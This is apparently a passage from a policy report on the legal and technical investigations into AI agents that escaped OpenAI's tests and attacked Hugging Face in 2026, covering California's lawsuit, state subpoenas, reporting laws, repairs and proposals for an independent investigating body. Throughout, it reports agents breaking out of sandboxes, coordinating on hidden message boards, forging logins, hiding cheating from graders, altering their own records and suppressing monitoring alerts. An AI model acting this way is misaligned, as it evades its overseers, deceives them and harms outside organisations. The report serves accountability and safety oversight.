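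A useful written permission would name the investigators and the dates it covers, and allow employees to discuss anything relevant except a short list of specific subjects. Excluding "sensitive information" could rule out almost everything in a safety inquiry, so the list needs entries as narrow as "the arrangement of layers in unreleased models". The permission should also specify whether employees may describe the safety consequences of an excluded design. The OpenAI researcher who told METR about the agents' training in August went beyond the agreed questions. OpenAI let METR publish the remark, but an employee today might reasonably keep quiet.

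The permission should specify which messaging systems employees may use and how long they must keep the messages. It should name someone who can answer questions about borderline material within a day or so, and protect employees who rely on the answer even if it is wrong. It should also allow private conversations and explain whether the investigators may later tell the company who said what. An Upjohn warning gives employees similar information about company lawyers, but attorney-client privilege does not normally protect an outside evaluator's interviews.

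The company would also have to promise not to punish anyone for a disclosure the permission covers, and to have someone outside management rule on any alleged breach before it dismisses the employee. None of this should limit her right to go to the authorities. She and the investigators should each keep a signed copy outside the company's systems, since an employee escorted out of the building loses access to her email the same day.

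## What subpoenas and lawsuits have reached

OpenAI cannot choose which dates a state investigation examines, as it could with METR. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026. On 16 November he sued it in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of thwarting his inquiry. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has brought over the agents' cyberattacks.

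### California's claims

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company under two laws. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it was removing safeguards during tests and had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

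The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine covering harm to a community or a considerable number of people. States have used it against polluters and opioid manufacturers. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on either claim.

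The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the judge counted misled customers instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court order changing how it tests models, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

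OpenAI's own records give grounds to challenge some of the allegations. The state's lawyers write that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's published account, its own staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials before the two companies shared what they knew. The state has stronger support for its allegation that OpenAI missed earlier signs, because OpenAI has admitted that staff saw agents misusing its systems in May and June.

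### What the figure of 80 incidents means

The most important new allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Bonta's press release uses "at least 80" instead, as Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) points out.

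Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), which relies on NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. The complaint's introduction gives the figure of 80 but not the 27. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says only that the state's number is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. If both figures are right, the public had not heard about roughly two thirds of the incidents. But the 27 depends on how one counts OpenAI's disclosures, some of which describe several events together.

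It is also unclear what counts as losing control. The introduction to the complaint does not define the phrase, and OpenAI may have used a different one when it spoke to the state. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, has referred publicly to "misaligned model activity". OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. That definition would cover both an agent that uploads a file to the internet in order to cite it and one that breaks into another company. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

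OpenAI had adopted its own rules for disclosing such cases two months before the lawsuit. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI released six reports and promised more. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases, which may involve warning outsiders or a wider safety review.

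The framework followed criticism of OpenAI's silence about the German wiki site its agents had hijacked. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because the hijacking was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In the framework, OpenAI promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

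That promise is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with some 50 unpublished cases in mid-November. OpenAI may have discovered many of them recently, placed them on the track without a deadline or decided that they were repetitive. A list giving a date, a one-line description and the reason it wasn't published for each case would show which explanation is right. Bonta requested something close to this when he asked for "the full universe of incidents".

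### What the subpoena produced

The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire. The state's lawyers say in the complaint that they received publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages contained only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. Infobae reports that OpenAI sent a 14-page letter about events it had already disclosed, without the documents Bonta had requested.

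OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes the comparison, citing the Medicare intrusion in Australia. Pusateri complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's technical report, stronger safeguards and disclosure framework as evidence of its openness.

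Both sides may be describing the same exchanges accurately, because a company can brief investigators repeatedly and still withhold the records they would need to check what it told them. Briefings are useful to a company for this reason and because its lawyers choose the topics.

Very little in the complaint's account of the attack appears to come from compelled records. The figures of 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 attackers match METR's report. OpenAI itself had published an account of the 27 June alert and the 7 July restart. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also relied on an early October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

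OpenAI may not have been legally compelled to disclose even the count of 80. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI "admitted" it to their office, which could mean a formal answer to the subpoena or a remark in a briefing. Still, OpenAI had not made the number public, so the investigation probably prompted the disclosure.

The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. OpenAI's instructions to staff, its leak investigation and the emails in which employees reportedly warned executives about monitoring would be relevant to that claim. If the state obtains them, it may learn whether managers understood the danger before July, a question METR could not investigate.

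Bonta has sought evidence from individuals as well as from the company. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office invited anyone with relevant information to contact it. California's whistleblower laws protect many employees who respond.

### What a lawsuit can add

A company can resist an investigative subpoena until a court enforces it. Bonta's lawsuit gave him access to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. His lawyers can demand documents and written answers, and question employees under oath. If OpenAI refuses without a good reason, the judge can fine it or, in an extreme case, decide disputed facts against it.

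Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow, who covers lawsuits against technology companies, agreed that court cases can draw information out of companies that treat their technology as a black box, unless the parties settle before trial. A settlement is a serious possibility because it would let California secure safety changes quickly and could spare OpenAI's executives from testifying. Cruise's settlements brought admissions and penalties, but the best public evidence about its executives came from its own law firm's report.

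Discovery also does not make everything public. Companies usually persuade judges to keep trade secrets confidential, and OpenAI would have a good case for sealing details of its unreleased models, but a weaker one for sealing an email about whether to delay a test. Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal that was missing from WilmerHale's summary, but not until nearly two years after the dismissal.

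### Alabama's subpoena and the letter from 15 states

Other states acted sooner. On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to Sam Altman demanding that OpenAI preserve every record of the breach. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that the demand covered any notes the agent had left "apparently for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls.

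The letter could not force OpenAI to hand anything over, but after receiving it, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not foreseen a lawsuit. If staff set relevant messages to auto-delete after 3 August, including on private phones, the company would find that harder to defend.

The letter also shows how much outsiders depend on a company's first account. The attorneys general repeated OpenAI's July explanation that the agent had attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). But three weeks after the letter, OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the answers.

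Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 21 August to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Six of the subpoena's 16 requests follow the wording of the earlier letter almost exactly, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

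The Alabama Attorney General's definition of the "July 2026 Intrusion" is much wider than the scope OpenAI gave METR. It covers the Hugging Face attack and any event "relating in any way" to an incident that month in which OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to a computer, account or network (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). The definition would include the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network and, arguably, the message boards of May and June. It would cover the Medicare intrusion, which happened in June, only if that intrusion was connected to a July incident.

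Marshall also asked for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Investigators need such names because a warning is the best evidence that managers knew of a risk. But employees may have spoken up in confidence, and the list would pass through company lawyers, who could use it to identify the critics. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the 15 attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. It would have been safer to ask for the warnings first, with job titles instead of names, and to ask for identities only where an interview was necessary.

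OpenAI responded to Alabama's announcement by publicly promising to share a technical report with the authorities and publish its findings. It published the report five days later. The report answers many questions about the agents, but it names no employees, so it cannot satisfy the request for information on who had warned whom.

### Federal, city and Australian inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in an industry-wide investigation. The agency can order a company to produce documents and written answers, and can ask a federal court to enforce the order. It must generally keep what it receives confidential, so the public may learn little until it sues or settles. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

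Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach. A senator acting alone cannot compel answers, because only a committee or authorised subcommittee can issue a subpoena. OpenAI could refuse without legal penalty, although deliberately lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even when the answers are voluntary. A letter is fast, and both sides can publish it, but the company can dwell on the easy questions and answer the hard ones vaguely.

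Australia's parliament held a hearing on 6 October, less than a month after OpenAI told the government about the Medicare intrusion. Parliament can summon witnesses, demand documents, and fine or imprison people who defy it. But in practice those penalties reach only people and companies within Australia, and the staff who ran OpenAI's tests work mainly in California.

The New York City Council also has subpoena power, but it must go to a state court to punish anyone who ignores a subpoena. SpaceX's AI unit, which develops the Grok chatbot, missed a council hearing despite being subpoenaed, probably because the company thought the council might not bother to enforce the subpoena. It agreed to appear after the council threatened to take it to court.

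| Inquiry | Legal power | What investigators sought | If the company refuses | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Subpoena, then a lawsuit | Details of all known incidents | A judge can order disclosure and impose penalties | The complaint, and later court filings unless sealed |
| Alabama | Subpoena under consumer protection law | Sixteen categories of records and names | The state can ask a court to enforce it | The subpoena |
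| FTC | Orders for documents and answers | Evidence about safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic | The agency can ask a federal court to enforce them | Usually little before a lawsuit or settlement |
| Senator Hawley | None without a committee | Answers to 16 questions | A committee could issue a subpoena | Whatever either side publishes |
| Australian parliament | Summons | Testimony and documents | Fines or prison, in practice only within Australia | Usually the hearing itself |
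| New York City Council | Subpoena | Testimony from SpaceX's AI unit | The council can ask a state court to enforce it | The hearing itself |

Public hearings are the quickest way to get an executive's answers on the record, but legislators often have only minutes each to ask questions and few internal documents to check the answers against. An agency with subpoena power can spend months studying documents before questioning a witness. Sharing evidence between legislatures and agencies would help, but confidentiality rules often prevent it.

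Hugging Face, METR and CrowdStrike also hold evidence about the July attack. A private confidentiality agreement does not normally defeat a subpoena, so a state could subpoena METR's unredacted report. But AI developers might then let in fewer outside investigators, or forbid them to keep copies.

### Witnesses who appear but cannot remember

Even a witness who appears and cooperates may reveal little. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified for nearly 12 hours in December 2026. He often said he did not recall, and he acknowledged deleting messages. The questions were about export controls on advanced chips, not a safety failure, but an AI developer's executives could answer questions about a safety failure in the same way.

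A witness who falsely claims not to remember is committing perjury, but that is very hard to prove without a record showing that he discussed the matter recently or often. Busy executives do sometimes forget. Investigators can show a witness his own emails, which may revive his memory or at least make his claim less believable. If he has deleted the messages, they must look for the other person's copy. As with Google's chats, whether the deletion was improper depends on whether he had a duty to keep the messages at the time.

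### Privilege, silence, borders and delay

OpenAI may claim attorney-client privilege over CrowdStrike's analysis, but not over its own server logs. Prosecutors and regulators can demand those logs and repeat the analysis. They would need engineers who understand OpenAI's systems, though, and few public agencies employ many such engineers.

Companies have no right to silence, so OpenAI cannot refuse to produce its records on the ground that they might incriminate it. Under federal law, an employee who keeps company records cannot refuse on that ground either. But an executive who might face charges under computer crime law could decline to testify, as Tolstedt did with the bank regulator. California's evidence rules, unlike the federal ones, forbid unfavourable inferences from that silence even in civil cases, so Bonta's lawyers would need other evidence to prove what the executive knew.

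National borders are a bigger obstacle for foreign governments than for American states. An Australian investigator who wants testimony from an engineer in San Francisco usually needs either her consent or help from American authorities. Criminal investigators can request that help under a treaty, though the process is often slow, and a parliamentary committee has a weaker claim to it. Australia holds the logs of its own portal, so OpenAI cannot withhold them, but they cannot show what OpenAI's staff knew or when.

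Delay helps the company in all of these inquiries. Each dispute over a document can take months, while witnesses change jobs and memories fade. Meanwhile the company keeps testing new models with the practices under investigation, unless it changes them voluntarily. According to the complaint, the pause in training that OpenAI announced on 25 September ended on 1 October, the day after Bonta served his subpoena. OpenAI may have had adequate safeguards by then, but Bonta had no way to check before training resumed.

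### Incident reports that need no subpoena

A legal duty to report incidents avoids some of this delay because the authority does not have to find out about an incident before asking about it. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

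The July attack may have fallen outside that duty because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a very high threshold. Dealing with the attack took Hugging Face's security team weeks, according to Infobae, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

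The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. One can reasonably argue that the attack qualified, because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, and agents hid their cheating from the automated grader and altered records of their own actions. OpenAI could answer that the agents rarely tried to deceive people and that breaking into a website for AI models does not show that a catastrophe has become more likely.

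Both readings are plausible, which is a defect in a reporting law because the company decides first whether an incident qualifies, and a regulator that never receives a report cannot easily challenge that decision. OpenAI has itself asked California to toughen an AI safety law, according to The Next Web. The simplest change would be to require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer, even if no one is injured.

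Such a report might still not reach the public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides for anonymised annual summaries instead. Secrecy is sensible while a security hole is open, but there is less reason for it once the company has repaired the hole.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. California alleges that OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire. The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, but a court hearing an unfair competition claim can consider violations of other statutes. The state could therefore win by showing that OpenAI broke its safety promises, even if the company had no duty to report the July attack.

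New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. But legislators revised the act to follow California's law closely, so it might not cover an attack like the one in July, for similar reasons. The shorter deadline also does little when developers are slow to discover an incident. Anthropic took more than six months to find its January break-in, and neither law's reporting deadline would have started before then.

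The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for documents and other information it needs to check compliance with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to the model, which would allow the kind of experiment METR could not run on OpenAI's deactivated research model.

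Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act largely excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. OpenAI had never released the research model behind most of the attack, so the Commission would have the clearest case for applying the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

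## Joining investigation to repair

California's lawsuit may take years to establish what OpenAI's managers knew, but the company was training new models again within weeks of discovering the attack on Hugging Face. A developer has to make a dangerous system safe long before anyone can fully explain what it did. Repair and investigation interfere with each other because engineers want to change the system at once, while investigators want to examine it as it was.

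### Repairs that came before the explanation

OpenAI tried a quick repair before the attack. When staff rebuilt Artifactory after the outage of early July 2026, they removed the login that the agents had shared. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also blocked the faulty function that had given agents administrator rights and restricted the requests that agents could send. The repair seemed to work at first, and three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But just after midnight on 8 July, the day after tests resumed, agents got back onto the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. They used folder names to write messages on their new message board.

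OpenAI had closed the holes that agents had already used, but agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service through which they could reach the internet. The research model had also been in training while the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned the habit of cooperating there, which no repair to Artifactory could undo. Preserving evidence does little for safety unless someone has to study it before the restart. The Artifactory storage that OpenAI had preserved on 5 July should have contained evidence of the agents' cooperation, but the company restarted the tests before its leaders understood what the messages meant.

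Leaving evidence on a working system is dangerous too. On 19 July, agents running on another model found code for forging logins and parts of a secret key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator access. Investigators would have wanted to keep the code and key parts, but in a sealed copy.

OpenAI responded more carefully on 20 July. It preserved the files that agents had stored on an outside service and removed them from public view. It also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created, and began rebuilding the compromised servers. Its account does not mention whether staff copied those servers first.

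By 23 July the company had also secured the research model's weights, but on 29 July it found another version of the model still running. A company can lose witnesses as easily as records, as happened when Cruise laid off staff before its lawyers had interviewed them.

### Pausing and restarting training

A pause reduces the danger without destroying evidence, so it is often the best first repair. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training of the research model and the models derived from it. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had also paused deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in a September post, *Path to Astra*, that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, two days after publishing its technical report and repair plan.

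On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on the web addresses it could look up, then sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The incident was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it came only 23 days after the August restart, and the agent got past the type of control that OpenAI had just promised to strengthen. OpenAI said it would resume the work once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI could judge. California's lawyers say the work resumed on 1 October.

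Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It halted the evaluations in response to a known cause, since its models had attacked real companies through an internet connection that the test environments should not have had. The training pause looks more like a precaution, because the break-ins had happened in tests, not in training. A company can take a precaution without proof of a cause, but it needs to decide in advance what evidence would justify ending it.

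### Which repairs rested on known causes

OpenAI's plan of action has four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The evidence behind them is uneven.

| Repair | How well OpenAI had established the cause | Who had checked the repair by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict outbound connections and run risky code in isolated virtual machines | Well, because logs showed how the agents got out | OpenAI; no outsider had published a test |
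| Monitor agents' reasoning during training and tests | Well, because these tests had no such monitors | METR and Redwood tested an earlier version but had not confirmed the fixes |
| Change how models learn | Partly, because rewarded cheating is a plausible cause | OpenAI, in preliminary experiments; outside assessments were unfinished |
| Clarify who reports a warning and who can stop a test | Partly, because OpenAI had not explained why early warnings led to so little | OpenAI; no outsider had published a test |

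An advisory group of OpenAI's own safety leaders reviewed the plan, as did the board's safety committee. OpenAI did not claim that CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped with its investigation, had tested the finished repairs.

Containment has the firmest basis and depends least on knowing why the agents attacked. A closed connection stops an agent whether it is trying to steal answers or hide its cheating.

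The monitoring plan would also have changed the decision on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the test continue. Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If they cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses, including a trick that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. It received a 61-page report on the tests, but the public got only a broad summary in October, and the evaluators could not independently disclose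 what OpenAI had redacted.

The training repairs are the hardest to judge. OpenAI believes its agents learned from an official collaboration tool that working together is useful, then began cooperating through channels nobody had given them. It plans to reward models for staying within bounds and penalise misconduct. But OpenAI researchers had reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI did not specify whether the new rewards would depend on a model's written reasoning. If they do, the repair could make that reasoning less reliable, and it was the most useful evidence in explaining the July attack.

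In other preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in its Codex coding product. Attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate. This is encouraging for customers, but the July agents had ignored instructions that limited them to one weakness. An outside laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

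### METR's plan for finding out why

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could study an AI system's tendencies to act in certain ways after an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what the root causes were and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address them. OpenAI excluded its repairs from METR's investigation, which began on 29 July.

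METR suggested several kinds of evidence. If investigators can run the original model, they can repeat the incident and change one condition at a time. For example, they might remove the impossible tasks or give agents an approved way to give up. If far fewer agents then tried to escape, the original condition probably contributed to the attack.

A single re-enactment proves little because agents behave differently from run to run. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, investigators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. They also have to contain a model that has escaped before, and it may behave better if it recognises the re-enactment.

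Complete transcripts are easier for a developer to provide, since it normally has them already. They show the order of events and the reasons an agent wrote down, but the agent may have left out some of what influenced it. It may also alter the record. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence.

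Staff interviews can show what engineers intended a model to learn and why a safeguard was missing. But they take time from people who are also needed for the repairs. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers has also made talking to outsiders look riskier.

To find out how often similar behaviour occurred in training, METR proposed giving an AI model a written description of the behaviour and having it search the training data. Suppose a million training runs include 100 real cases, and the search finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Only one in 12 of its roughly 1,090 results would be genuine. Investigators would have to check them all, and the developer would have to give outsiders access to some of its most closely guarded data. Even an accurate count would show only that the behaviour occurred in training and perhaps earned a reward.

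METR suggested a stronger test of cause called ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. OpenAI could test its theory by training a version without the collaboration exercises and seeing whether its agents still build message boards.

Retraining a large model is very expensive. Researchers could save money by using a smaller one, but it might lack the skill to escape. The result can also mislead if several parts of the training teach the same habit, because removing only one may change nothing.

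METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Other developers can act on those facts before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's first, short announcement.

The danger is that no second report follows the first. METR's August investigation was close to this narrow version, and METR's list of publications up to early November includes no later root-cause study of the attack.

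### How plane crash investigators handle the conflict

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), orders repairs. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar planes the next day. It approved an inspection procedure less than three weeks later, and planes that passed could fly again. The NTSB did not announce its conclusions until June 2025, when it blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. The FAA could act before it had the full explanation, and the NTSB did not have to rush its investigation to get the planes back in service.

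After an accident, an airline must preserve the wreckage and relevant records for the NTSB. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. It usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, much as METR recommends for AI incidents.

The companies involved normally take part in the investigation because their engineers understand the machine. They cannot send lawyers to represent them, and they do not take part in the board's analysis, although they can propose findings. The board can punish a participant that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigation information after the company shared non-public details with journalists.

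Even with its legal powers, the board could not get all the evidence it sought. Its chair told senators in March 2024 that Boeing had found no record of the work on the panel and no longer had the relevant security video. The manager of the team that handled such panels was on medical leave and could not give an interview.

The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. It relies on publicity and on the FAA, which can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's reports as evidence. They can still use the facts its investigators collected, but they cannot show a jury the board's opinion of the cause. This makes it less risky for a company's engineers to be frank, though it does not protect them from prosecution.

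### The case for an AI equivalent

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a similar body in The Guardian in September 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article at length. They argued that only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the attack, and that no government agency had both the mandate and the technical expertise to do so. Their proposed body could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine AI systems, and work with outside experts such as METR.

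They would also limit its powers in order to protect developers' legitimate interests. An investigation would open only after a clear trigger and cover only the incident itself. The law would protect certain confidential information, and a single agency would have priority so that a company did not face several investigations at once. The limit to one incident needs careful drafting, because the cause may arise long before the harm. If the law had defined the incident as the three-day attack on Hugging Face, investigators might have had no right to examine the messages that agents exchanged in May.

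Developers could object that government investigators might leak their secrets. Legal protection would reduce that risk, and investigators could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises. But some secrets, such as how a developer trained a model, may also explain the failure. The law would have to let the investigating body publish a plain description of the cause even when it withheld the technical details.

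A more practical difficulty is hiring experts, since AI developers pay far more than the government does. Borrowing METR's staff would help, but METR needs the developers' goodwill for its other work and might soften its findings even if it were there at the government's invitation, so the body would need at least a few senior engineers of its own.

A developer may have replaced the model before a two-year investigation ends, which is a good reason to publish preliminary facts and to let a regulator impose temporary restrictions. The eventual explanation would still be useful, since developers carry training methods from one model to the next.

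The most serious objection is that companies would stop looking for incidents if every discovery could bring in federal investigators. Aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reporting systems in aviation and health care collect near misses as well as accidents. An AI body could similarly accept reports of minor incidents in confidence while requiring companies to disclose every break-in at another organisation.

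The threshold for a full investigation would need to be high. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or other safeguards, most of them with no known harm.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board studied major cyberattacks without subpoena power. In 2024, it published a harshly critical report on security failures at Microsoft. The Trump administration shut the board down in January 2025.

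Senator Markey's bill comes closest to the NTSB model. According to The Indian Express, two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would together create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) uses the July attack to argue for such a switch. A shutdown law should also require the developer to keep the model and its logs, because an emergency stop could otherwise destroy the evidence needed to explain the failure.

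California legislators were separately considering SB 813, which concerns independent organisations that verify AI safety, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter said that policymakers needed reliable facts about how AI systems had behaved. But Congress was unlikely to act quickly on them. The chance of federal AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*.

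### Who can hold a company to its repairs

Until Congress creates such a body, four other arrangements could help findings lead to repairs. They differ mainly in what happens if the company ignores unfavorable findings.

| Arrangement | If the company ignores a problem | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | They can publish, within agreed limits | Working at Anthropic; OpenAI had signed more limited agreements |
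| Safety case before training resumes | Whoever reviews it can refuse the restart | OpenAI used safety cases; no outsider had to approve a restart |
| Outside auditor reporting to a board committee | The directors can overrule management | Promised under the White House accord |
| Court-backed monitor | A judge can penalise the company | Possible under existing law; no known case at a developer over its agents |

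Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to a Reuters report on NDTV's website, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

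These terms are much better than those METR had accepted earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it neither did so nor removed anything from it.

Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged information from METR, as well as its model designs. After an incident, Anthropic's lawyers might investigate how a manager had handled a warning, and privilege could keep all of their work from METR. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

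OpenAI's November agreements cover some of the questions its technical report left open. Apollo will test whether training rewarded models for working against their developers' intentions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo's work will take four months, so it will probably reach its conclusions in spring 2027, after OpenAI has done much more training.

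NPR reports that one critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap, because the best evidence about Cruise's executives came from their chat messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

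A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people in 1988. Operators cannot start until the regulator accepts their safety case.

The method suits a restart after an AI incident because each claim depends on specific evidence. If a log shows that an agent reached the internet, the claim that agents cannot reach it fails, and so does any conclusion that relied on that claim. OpenAI described its new assessments as "complementing our safety cases", according to thezvi, but the company can still restart training on its own judgment.

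An outside auditor who reports to a board committee can reach directors without going through management. OpenAI, Anthropic and other major developers promised independent auditors in the White House accord they signed in September, but the accord is voluntary.

The choice of auditor also matters. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already have a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms with other significant business with a developer should not do this job. They are right because a firm that expects other contracts from the developer has a reason to go easy on it.

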